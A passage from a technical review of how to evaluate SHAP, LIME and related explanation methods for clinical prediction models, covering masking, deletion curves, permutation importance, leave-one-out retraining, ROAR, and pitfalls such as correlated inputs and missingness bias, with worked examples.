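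Brankovic and colleagues conclude that nobody should use an explanation to choose a treatment unless different methods agree, changing the inputs changes the model's output, and the result matches what happens to real patients. They add that an imperfect explanation could still help a clinician who knows little about the patient. *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, is subtitled "Untrustworthy but could be useful". An explanation could plausibly be useful as a prompt to look at the patient, but the study did not test whether clinicians made better decisions.

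### SHAP against LIME on the same model

Keeping the model fixed and changing only the explanation method gives a cleaner comparison. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, trained a random forest on each of four public healthcare datasets and explained each forest with TreeSHAP and LIME. They also measured how often LIME's linear model gave the same yes-or-no decision as the forest.

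| Table | LIME matches the forest's decision | Rank agreement between LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 93% | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 54% | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes | 92% | 0.66 |

For diabetic retinopathy, LIME's linear model matched the forest's decisions only slightly more than half the time. Its predicted probabilities differed from the forest's by 0.17 on average, enough to reverse a decision when the forest's prediction is near 50%. LIME's software reports how well the linear model fits, so users can check for this problem before reading any coefficients.

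SHAP's reconstruction of the forest's probabilities scored a perfect 1.000 on all four tables. As Qureshi and colleagues rightly say, local accuracy guarantees this score, so it isn't empirical evidence in SHAP's favor. A worthless explanation that divided the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction equally among all the inputs would also score 1.000.

The poor fit may explain the low rank agreement on retinopathy, but it can't explain the result on breast cancer, where LIME matched 98% of decisions and still ranked the inputs differently from SHAP. Redundancy is a more likely cause there, because the 30 inputs include several overlapping measures of size and shape, such as area and perimeter. Agreement also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5 on three of the four tables.

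Qureshi's team then added a small amount of random noise to each patient's values and explained the prediction again. LIME's scores shifted by a total of 0.04 to 0.07 per patient, and SHAP's by 0.013 or less. The test is rough because it added the same amount of noise to every column, including category codes, where a value of 1.01 has no meaning. A forest's output also changes in steps, so a small change in the inputs often leaves it unchanged.

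In the hepatitis C study, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs. The average was 3.35, compared with about two expected by chance. The comparison was uneven because SHAP ranked inputs for the whole cohort, while LIME explained one patient per disease stage. The overlap was lowest for the logistic regression, the simplest of the five models and the one LIME's linear approximation should fit best. This suggests that comparing global with local explanations lowered the overlap more than any fault in either method did.

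Older studies of other kinds of data also differ on how closely explanation methods agree. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, compared LIME, SHAP and a third masking-based method, RISE, on 56 mammograms. Any two methods shared 20% to 30% of their most important pixels, and all three shared under 10%, although the model was 96% accurate. By contrast, *Can we explain machine learning-based prediction for rupture status assessments* reports that LIME and SHAP gave essentially the same reasons for a boosted-tree model's predictions about brain aneurysms.

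### What disagreement and agreement can show

Brankovic and colleagues infer from disagreement between methods that at least some of the explanations are incorrect. This inference is valid only if the methods estimate the same quantity. SHAP and LIME estimate different quantities, as their different scores for blood pressure in the lactate example showed. Two runs of KernelSHAP with the same model, patient and background estimate the same quantity, so any difference between them is an error.

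Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, ranked 12 inputs of a diabetes model by SHAP, by LIME and by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each input. No two of the rankings correlated significantly. High blood pressure came first by SHAP, eighth by LIME and last by shuffling. They defend this disagreement by arguing that SHAP includes blood pressure's interaction with high cholesterol, that LIME's linear model can't represent that interaction, and that correlated inputs compensate when blood pressure is shuffled.

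Each part of this account is possible, but the paper doesn't test it, for example by shuffling blood pressure and cholesterol together. It also uses correlation to explain opposite results. It attributes blood pressure's low rank by shuffling to related inputs that can replace it, and the second-place rank of eating vegetables to its relation to other healthy habits. An explanation that fits either outcome doesn't explain much. The paper also gives two different values for its highest correlation, 0.24 and 0.11, so its numbers are better treated as an illustration than as measurements. Saying that the methods answer different questions is a good defence only when the analyst can say which question each one answers and check the answer.

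Some disagreement between runs is harmless because it concerns inputs that hardly affect the output. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict long hospital stays. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's ten top-ranked words one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. It therefore doesn't matter to a reader if two runs differ only in the order of the seventh and eighth words. The researchers also warn that LIME's lists can change between runs, but they didn't measure this.

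Many of the top-ranked words were formatting marks or common words such as "no" and "and". Miok and colleagues count this as a weakness of LIME. It suggests that the explanations are implausible, but not necessarily that they are unfaithful, because the classifier may have used those words. The classifier also gave 86 of 500 garbled versions of an invented note a probability above 0.75 of a long stay, so it can assign a high probability to incoherent text.

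Practitioners rarely have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of such explanations. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The explanation that more methods support can still be wrong, because methods can share a mistake.

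For the second version of the creatinine and urea model, for example, interventional SHAP gives creatinine 0.325 and urea −0.075, while LIME with equal weights over the four combinations gives 0.65 and −0.15. The order and signs match, so every agreement measure in the table above would give a perfect score. But both methods make high urea look protective because they run the model on impossible patients.

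Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. Agreement in such a model is partly a product of its training objective, so it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right. The explanations may be more faithful than before, for instance if training made the model simpler, but checking this requires changing the inputs and recording the model's outputs.

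## Removing inputs: the procedures and what each one measures

Some ablation procedures take two runs of a model, and others require training it hundreds of times. Masking an input, or shuffling its values between patients, leaves the trained model unchanged, so the result measures how much that model relies on the input. Retraining without the input produces a different model and measures whether the remaining data are enough to make the prediction.

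### Masking one input for one patient

The cheapest test replaces one value in one patient's record.

1. Run the model on the record as it stands.
2. Replace input j with a reference value b and leave all the other inputs alone.
3. Run the same model again and subtract the new output from the old one.

drop for input j = f(x) − f(x₋ⱼ, bⱼ)

Here x₋ⱼ stands for all the patient's inputs except j. An analyst with a set of background patients can repeat steps 2 and 3 with each patient's value and average the drops. It is also useful to record the average absolute change, because increases and decreases can cancel out. If the patient's heart rate is near the middle of the range, for example, higher replacements may raise the predicted risk and lower ones may reduce it by the same amount. The average drop would then be zero even though the model uses heart rate.

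The lactate model, risk = 0.10 + 0.30·L + 0.20·L·H, gives the patient with both findings a risk of 0.60. Replacing only the lactate with the reference patient's normal value lowers the risk to 0.10, and replacing only the blood pressure lowers it to 0.40.

| | Lactate | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when masked | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| SHAP score | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The drops sum to 0.70, although the patient's risk exceeds the reference patient's by only 0.50. The joint effect of 0.20 occurs only when both findings are present, so masking either one removes all of it, and the sum includes it twice. SHAP assigns half of the joint effect to each finding.

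The drops show what the model would output without a finding. If a ward alarm goes off at a risk of 0.30, it would stay silent without the high lactate but still go off without the low blood pressure. The SHAP scores can't be used this way, because 0.60 − 0.40 is 0.20, a risk this model never outputs. They are useful for dividing the whole 0.50 between the findings, for example in a bar chart whose bars must add up. A check of SHAP against masking should therefore compare the order of the inputs, since the sizes need not match.

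The drops from masking features one at a time can also sum to less than the drop from masking them together. Suppose a model outputs 0.60 if either of two tests is positive and 0.10 otherwise. For a patient with two positive tests, masking either one changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 0.60, while SHAP gives each test 0.25.

Masking each of eCARTv5's 97 inputs in turn takes 98 model runs per patient with one reference patient, and 9,701 with 100 background patients.

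### Deleting inputs in ranked order

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking by masking inputs cumulatively.

1. Rank the patient's inputs by attribution score.
2. Mask the top-ranked input, run the model and record the output.
3. Leave that input masked, mask the next one as well, and continue down the list.
4. Plot the output against the number of masked inputs, and add curves for several random orders.

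The average drop over the first K steps summarises the curve:

average drop = (1/K) Σ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 1 to K,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the record with the top k inputs masked. In the lactate model, SHAP's order takes the risk from 0.60 to 0.10 and leaves it there, an average drop of 0.50. The reverse order passes through 0.40 and averages 0.35. A random order would average 0.425.

If the plot shows predicted risk, the analyst should rank inputs by signed score, so that masking starts with the inputs that raise the risk. Ranking by absolute score mixes inputs that raise the risk with inputs that lower it, and the effects of masking them can cancel out.

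Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this test on six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air. Replacing the five top-ranked inputs with their training averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points with SHAP's ranking, 16.3 with LIME's and 4.7 with a random order. Because 43 of the 47 inputs are yes/no indicators, which can't take an average value, they repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were similar, at 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points.

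Balfaqih and Arief conclude that both methods pick out inputs that the models use. This seems right, but a random order is a weak baseline here because most of the 47 inputs barely matter to any of the models. Ranking the inputs by masking them one at a time would be a harder comparison. It would take 48 model runs, while Balfaqih and Arief's KernelSHAP settings needed 10,000 per explanation.

Raw curves from different models are hard to compare because the models start from different levels of performance. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, rescale the curve for time-series forecasts so that performance U is 1 with nothing masked and 0 with everything masked. They then give early losses more weight:

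S = Σ βʲ⁻¹ (Uⱼ₋₁ − Uⱼ), with β = 0.8.

If we replace the error measure used by Zhao's team with predicted risk, SHAP's order for the lactate patient scores 1 and the reverse order scores 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88. The team also computes each ranking on one set of cases and scores it on another, which is good practice for any ranking meant to describe a whole cohort.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

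Many clinical displays show only a few inputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures for such a short list r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should weaken when the listed inputs are removed. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the listed inputs should support the prediction by themselves. For the lactate patient, the list "high lactate" has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.20. The list "low blood pressure" does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.50.

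Both measures depend on the length of the list, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over several cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words) and report random scores for comparison. Fan and colleagues use comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) as a single score for comparing explanations of models trained on hospital records.

Agreement with human readers is a different test from comprehensiveness, as one of the benchmark's tasks shows. The classifier read articles about clinical trials and predicted whether a treatment had changed an outcome. Its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text, matched the passages marked by human annotators far better than LIME did (0.506 against 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the weights' comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random, so the explanation was plausible but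 not faithful by this measure. LIME's comprehensiveness was also close to zero, at 0.006, and the classifier performed poorly, so the task is weak evidence about which method is better in general. On film reviews, where the classifier was accurate, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores.

Every value removed from a table of measurements has to be replaced with another, whereas a word can simply be deleted from a text. Sufficiency depends more on these replacement values than the other measure does, because it keeps only a few inputs and replaces the rest. Keeping five of eCARTv5's inputs, for example, means replacing the other 92, so the model receives a record that is almost entirely artificial.

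### SHAP and LIME also remove inputs

A masking test looks like an outside check on an attribution score, but SHAP and LIME are themselves built from masked predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and leave-one-out retraining, differ in only three choices:

- how the method removes an input, for example by inserting a fixed value, drawing from background data or training another model;
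- which behaviour it measures, such as one prediction or the error over a dataset;
- how it summarises the results, for example by removing inputs one at a time or averaging over coalitions.

If the test uses the same replacement values as the explanation, part of their agreement follows from the arithmetic. For example, the masking drop of 0.50 for lactate is one of the two effects that SHAP averages to get 0.40.

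Covert and colleagues measured this effect with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They computed one set of Shapley explanations by replacing pixels with zeros and another with a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's predictions when pixels are missing. They then deleted the top-ranked pixels under three conditions. The scores below are the average error during deletion, so higher is better.

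| Explanation computed with | Test inserts zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses a model trained with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

Each explanation outscored the other on the test that removed pixels the same way it did. The model trained with missing pixels does not exactly match either explanation's removal method, but Covert and colleagues point out that it measures the information in the pixels, not faithfulness to the original network. It also still favors explanations that, like the surrogate's, fill in missing pixels to be consistent with the visible ones.

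The same match may have helped SHAP outperform LIME in the lymphoedema study described earlier, because that test replaced feature values with those of other patients, as SHAP does using its background data.

A masking test that uses the same replacement values as the explanation can still expose sampling noise, programming errors and a poor summary, such as a LIME line that doesn't fit. It can't show whether those values were sensible, because a bad choice would affect both the explanation and the test. Repeating the test with a different kind of replacement helps. Balfaqih and Arief's two versions, one using averages and the other random draws, are only a partial check because both ignore the links between inputs, as KernelSHAP does.

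### Shuffling a column across patients

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's accuracy depends on an input across a cohort.

1. Compute the model's average error on patients who were not in the training data.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each patient receives another patient's value for that input.
3. Run the same model and compute the error again.
4. Repeat with several shuffles and average the increase.

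importance of input j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

Fisher and colleagues divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. Both versions need the patients' outcomes, which masking a single prediction does not.

A rise in error shows that the model uses the input, but not that the input is related to the disease. Ewald and colleagues simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical and had nothing to do with the outcome. The fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which was close to zero throughout the original data. Shuffling x₁ separated it from x₂, so the term no longer cancelled out and the error rose. The rise correctly measures the model's reliance on x₁, but it would mislead a researcher looking for biomarkers.

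Conditional permutation avoids such combinations by keeping the shuffled input consistent with the others. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a simple method. The analyst trains a small model to predict the input from the remaining inputs, shuffles the prediction errors between patients, and adds them back to the predictions. Suppose the small model predicts a creatinine of 140 µmol/L for a patient whose true value is 150. If the shuffle replaces this patient's error of 10 with another patient's error of −25, the new value is 115, which is still roughly consistent with the patient's other results.

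This requires one extra model per input, although a simple one may do, and it changes what the test measures. Ewald and colleagues prove that an input with non-zero conditional importance carries information about the outcome that the other inputs don't. A model can rely heavily on an input that the others predict perfectly, and that input's conditional importance will still be zero.

### Retraining without an input

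Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes the input before training.

1. Train the full model and compute its error on test patients.
2. Delete column j from the training and test data.
3. Train a new model with the same procedure and compute its error on the same patients.
4. Repeat both trainings with several seeds or data splits, and average the difference.

*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes the estimate for n test patients as

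LOCOⱼ = (1/n) Σ [L(f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ), y) − L(f(x), y)],

where L is the error for one patient, y is the outcome and f₋ⱼ is the retrained model. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of quantity "algorithm reliance" to separate it from the reliance of one fixed model.

The earlier creatinine example shows the difference. Creatinine and urea are both high in half of the patients and both normal in the rest. The model uses only creatinine, and predicts a risk of 0.60 when it is high and 0.10 when it is normal. The table gives the increase in average error, assuming that these risks are accurate and that error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

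| Procedure | Creatinine | Urea | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, same model | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Conditional shuffle, same model | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Remove and retrain | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Shuffling creatinine gives half of the patients the wrong level and moves their predicted risk by 0.50, so the error rises by 0.5 × 0.50² = 0.125. A model retrained without creatinine uses urea instead and predicts equally well. LOCO is therefore zero for both creatinine, the only input the original model uses, and urea, which it ignores. A model retrained without either input predicts the average risk of 0.35 for everyone. This is 0.25 away from each patient's true risk, so the error rises by 0.25² = 0.0625. Shuffling both inputs adds twice as much error because it feeds the original model wrong values, while the retrained model can predict the average.

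A rise in error after retraining without an input is better evidence about the original model than no rise. A clear rise suggests that the original used the input, provided that the new model is as well fitted. If the original had ignored the input, training could have produced the same model without it, and the error should not have gone up.

That condition can fail. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that errors in fitting the reduced model carry over into the LOCO estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, found systematic errors of this kind in random forests. They simulated an outcome with a strong linear effect of one input, and standard forests underestimated that input's importance by more as its correlation with the other 20 inputs increased. Fitting a linear regression first and then training the forest on the regression's errors largely removed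 the bias.

In *Identifying Systemic Lupus Erythematosus From Serum Proteomic Profiles Using Machine Learning*, Hocaoǧlu, Das and Sawalha (2026) used LOCO to follow up SHAP. They took the 32 proteins that ranked in the top 20 by SHAP or by either of two measures built into their boosted trees, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to rare diseases, was 0.42. Removing SCARB2, which SHAP had also ranked first, lowered it the most, by 0.024. Hocaoǧlu and colleagues infer from the small losses that a good model needs a comprehensive set of proteins. The losses are consistent with that, but they could also be small because the model relies on a few groups of interchangeable proteins, in which case a short panel might do nearly as well. Training a model on only the top few proteins would help distinguish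 these explanations.

### Leave-one-out importance and Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with Shapley values for the same purpose, measuring how much each input helps to predict the outcome in a population. Their Shapley values differ from the SHAP scores of a trained model because the value of each coalition comes from the best possible model for those inputs. With squared error, the Shapley value is then a weighted average of LOCO values, one for every smaller set of inputs to which input j could be added:

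Shapleyⱼ = Σ w(S) · LOCO(j, S)

In the creatinine example, creatinine lowers the error by 0.0625 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes after urea, so its Shapley value is 0.031. Urea gets the same value. This avoids LOCO's double zero, but Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree with researchers who present it as a solution to correlation. If ten inputs are identical copies of a strong predictor, each gets only a tenth of the credit, and with enough copies they all look unimportant. An input with no effect of its own can also get a large value because it is correlated with inputs that do have an effect.

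Their other objections concern the Shapley formula itself. Most small sets of inputs make poor models, and it isn't clear why a model's importance scores should depend on them. Importance need not be additive when inputs interact. A LOCO value is an increase in error, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no comparably direct meaning. Estimating Shapley values accurately can also require training thousands of models, because the number of sampled input sets has to grow with the number of patients.

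They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, however correlated the inputs are. If one input is a perfect copy of another, the result is zero divided by zero, which they consider the right answer because no data could separate the two. In non-linear models some distortion remains.

Covert and colleagues, by contrast, consider the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, because of its axioms and other desirable properties. Which view is more convincing depends partly on the purpose. Verdinelli and Wasserman's argument is strong for a researcher deciding which measurements to collect. It is weaker for explaining one patient's prediction, because a clinician may want scores that add up, and interventional SHAP gives a score of zero to an input that the trained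 model ignores.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) combines a deletion curve with retraining. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it for images.

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
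3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels and compare the curves.

Removing the inputs that a good ranking places highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing inputs at random. In tests on an older type of image network, three common gradient-based methods did no better than random.

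Hooker and colleagues retrain the network on altered images because the original may fail on them just from never having seen any like them. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%, so most of the fall was not due to lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also compared the tests on artificial data in which only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the label. They removed inputs according to a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues count the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. But all 16 inputs shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract that noise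 from the other four. The fitted model therefore probably did rely on the 12 inputs, and masking them without retraining detected this. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could manage without them, but it did not measure the original model's reliance on them.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may have been uninformative, or the remaining ones may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues also warn about models that select inputs, such as the lasso. A retrained lasso can switch to an input that the original had dropped, so the analyst should remove the unused inputs first. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR itself is biased toward blurry attributions.

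For tabular clinical data, the simplest way to remove inputs and retrain is to rank the inputs once for the whole cohort, delete the top k columns and train the model again. Comparing SHAP, LIME and random rankings at five values of k, with five seeds each, requires 75 training runs. That may take an afternoon for boosted trees, but it is impractical for many large networks.

### Removing a clinical group

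Removing creatinine alone tests little if the model also receives urea and estimated glomerular filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. The analyst can instead remove all the kidney tests at once. Ewald and colleagues give the retraining version as

importance of group G = average error of the model retrained without G − average error of the full model.

The group should include every input that carries information about the same measurement, such as trends, ratios and any field that records whether staff ordered the test. To instead measure how much the trained model relies on the group, the analyst shuffles or masks the whole group together, taking each patient's replacement values from a single donor patient so that they stay consistent with one another. A group's importance generally doesn't equal the sum of its members' importances, as the creatinine example showed.

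Grouping inputs by clinical category is easy to explain, but inputs in different categories can be correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building the group from the data. The analyst starts with one input, repeatedly adds the next input most correlated with it, and recomputes and plots LOCO at each step. A sharp rise in the plot shows where the group has come to include the inputs that could substitute for the first one.

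### Choosing a procedure

The costs below are for a model with 97 inputs, such as eCARTv5.

| Question | Procedure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Would this patient's prediction change without this input? | Mask the input | 2 runs per replacement value |
| Does the explanation rank the most influential inputs first? | Deletion curve, with random orders for comparison | 98 runs per patient and order |
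| Do the few inputs on the display account for the prediction? | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 3 runs per patient and cut-off |
| Which inputs does the model's accuracy depend on? | Shuffle each column | 97 passes through the test data per shuffle |
| Does this measurement predict the outcome by itself? | Train on it alone | 1 small training per seed |
| Could the hospital stop collecting this measurement? | LOCO | 1 training per input and seed |
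| Does a ranking find the most informative inputs? | ROAR | 1 training per ranking, cut-off and seed |
| Could a model do without the kidney tests? | Remove the group and retrain | 1 training per group and seed |

Access to the model often limits the choice of procedure before budget does. A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can mask and shuffle inputs if the software accepts edited records. For tables of correlated laboratory results, a sensible start is to shuffle whole clinical groups. An analyst who can retrain the model can then do so without the few groups that matter most or that the hospital would like to stop measuring. For images, individual pixels are too small to remove separately, so the analyst has to mask regions and choose what to fill them with. For series of vital signs, masking one hour's heart rate tests something different from masking the whole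 heart-rate record, because the model may be able to estimate the missing value from the hours around it.

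## How ablation misleads and which controls help

An ablation test can mislead in two ways. The output may stay the same even though the model uses the removed input, because a related input takes its place. Removing an irrelevant input may also change the output, because the model was not trained on records with that kind of gap. Controls can catch both errors, and most require only a few extra model runs.

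### When another input covers for the missing one

The previous section's model outputs a risk of 0.60 if either of two tests, say creatinine and urea, is positive and 0.10 otherwise. When both are positive, SHAP gives each test 0.25, but masking only one leaves the risk unchanged. Replacing both with normal values lowers the risk by 0.50, so the model depends on the pair. An analyst who masked one test at a time would miss this and might call the SHAP scores unfaithful.

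The effect of masking one marker depends on how the model combines the two markers, which the training data may not determine. In the hospital from the earlier examples, every patient has either both markers high or both normal. The four models below make identical predictions for all of them. The table shows how far each model's predicted risk falls when markers are masked for a patient with both high, using a reference patient with both normal.

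| What the model adds to 0.10 | Mask creatinine | Mask urea | Mask both | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 if creatinine is high | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0 |
| 0.25 for each high marker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0.50 if either marker is high | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0.50 only if both are high | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Masking both markers gives the same result for all four models. Masking only one gives different results because the models would make different predictions for a patient with only one high marker, but this hospital has no such patients.

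Subtracting the two single drops from the drop caused by masking both inputs together reveals this kind of cover. The result is 0.50 for the "either" model, zero for the first two models and −0.50 for the "both" model. A clearly positive result means that each input can stand in for the other.

Zhao and colleagues built this kind of redundancy into simulated time series. Two of the eight inputs were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the outcome, and the other six were noise. They masked both copies, took the resulting rise in the model's squared error as the pair's joint value, and measured how much of that rise each method attributed to the pair.

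| Correlation between the copies | Masking one at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

The last row shows no real difference, because both figures varied widely between runs. The 50% in the first row probably arises because the model averages the two copies. If it does, masking one copy removes half of the signal and adds a quarter of the squared error that masking both would add, so the two single-copy effects sum to half of the joint effect.

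However, Shapley values don't reliably fix this problem. The values in the table treat each input at each time step as a separate player. When Zhao's team treated each input's whole history as one player and computed the Shapley values exactly, the two copies together received 347% of their joint value, split unevenly. One likely reason is that deleting one copy's whole history while keeping the other produces data far from anything in the training set.

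A positive Shapley value also doesn't show that an input is necessary. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three inputs in a chain. With clinical labels added, the inputs are yesterday's creatinine, this morning's and the latest one. Each reading equals the previous one plus a random change, and the outcome equals the latest reading plus noise. Once the latest reading is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values, based on explained variance, are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the latest reading.

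Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the smallest contribution over all orders instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1. This identifies redundant inputs if an input that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to any larger set. That assumption fails for the outcome in the first section that occurs when exactly one of two findings is present, because each finding is useful only in combination with the other. If two inputs are perfect copies, the minimum is zero for both, so an analyst who dropped every input with a zero would lose the signal they carry.

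Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, found redundancy in real health data. He trained a logistic regression to identify diabetes in 24,000 people, half of whom had the disease. SHAP ranked general health first, with about 19% of the total score. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell only from 0.732 to 0.722 after retraining without general health. Also removing the next four inputs in the ranking (body mass index, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and age) lowered it to 0.619.

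SHAP may have chosen the right input even though the first drop was small, because the data also include difficulty walking and poor physical health, which probably carry much of the same information. Salih makes a similar point about correlated inputs in general, and proposes comparing the new F1 score with an expected range, which is the old score plus or minus the top input's share of the SHAP total. The range here is 0.59 to 0.87, which is so wide that almost any explanation would pass.

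Later in the sequence, removing an input sometimes raised the F1 score. When Salih removed the record of a past stroke, the score rose from 0.516 to 0.672. He suggests that the remaining inputs may work better without it. But in a sample where half the people have diabetes, labelling everyone diabetic gives an F1 score of 0.667, so the new model may have labelled nearly everyone diabetic. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off and would avoid this problem. Salih also trained and tested the models on the same people, so the scores don't show how well the models would predict diabetes in new patients.

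The remedy for redundancy is to remove correlated inputs together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, say the most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of inputs together and retrain the model. But group removal loses detail, since it can show that a model needs some measure of kidney function but not which one it uses. Masking more inputs at once also makes the record less like the training data.

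### Records unlike any in the training data

Shuffling one column breaks its relationship to the other columns. Interventional SHAP does the same when it fills in absent inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated inputs. One simulation generated an outcome from ten inputs with known coefficients. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling should have ranked all five equally, but in random forests and neural networks it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. In a linear regression, it ranked the inputs correctly.

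They explain the error with a smaller example, in which the outcome depends on x₁ alone but x₂ tends to rise and fall with it. The training data contain almost no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such a case, each tree predicts an average of training cases, some of which resemble it in x₁ and others in x₂. The forest's output therefore depends on x₂ for the kind of case that shuffling creates. Neural networks make different errors on these cases, because their outputs vary widely from one training run to the next.

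The size of the problem depends on the type of model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained several models on a standard dataset of 506 house-price records. For a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84, so giving each house the prediction for some other house would produce a squared error of only about 170. The model must have predicted prices far outside the real range for the shuffled records.

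When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled only the part of the zoning variable that the other inputs don't predict, the error rose by 0.72. With a second method for keeping the values realistic, it rose by 54, so the result still depended heavily on the method. SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax input a score of 448, and some of the mixed records used to calculate that score had predictions near −1,000.

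Restricting the shuffling changed the random forest's results much less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price of −1,000. This is somewhat reassuring for clinical models built from trees, but Hooker and Mentch's simulations show that a forest can still rank correlated inputs too high.

### Missingness bias

Images have no natural "missing" value, so analysts usually black out the region they want to remove. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network for classifying photographs, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. As they blacked out random squares, its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. They named this shift missingness bias. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant regions first.

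*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to healthy. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards healthy, even when they left the central areas most likely to contain a tumour unmasked.

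If blacking out any region of an image makes the model less likely to predict a tumour, LIME and SHAP scores computed with black squares will make every region seem to support the diagnosis, and so will a deletion curve made with the same squares.

The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

missingness bias = Σ p_c · ln(p_c / q_c), summed over the classes c.

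Here q_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p_c is the same share for masked inputs. If the model classifies half of the intact scans and 80% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The bias is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged.

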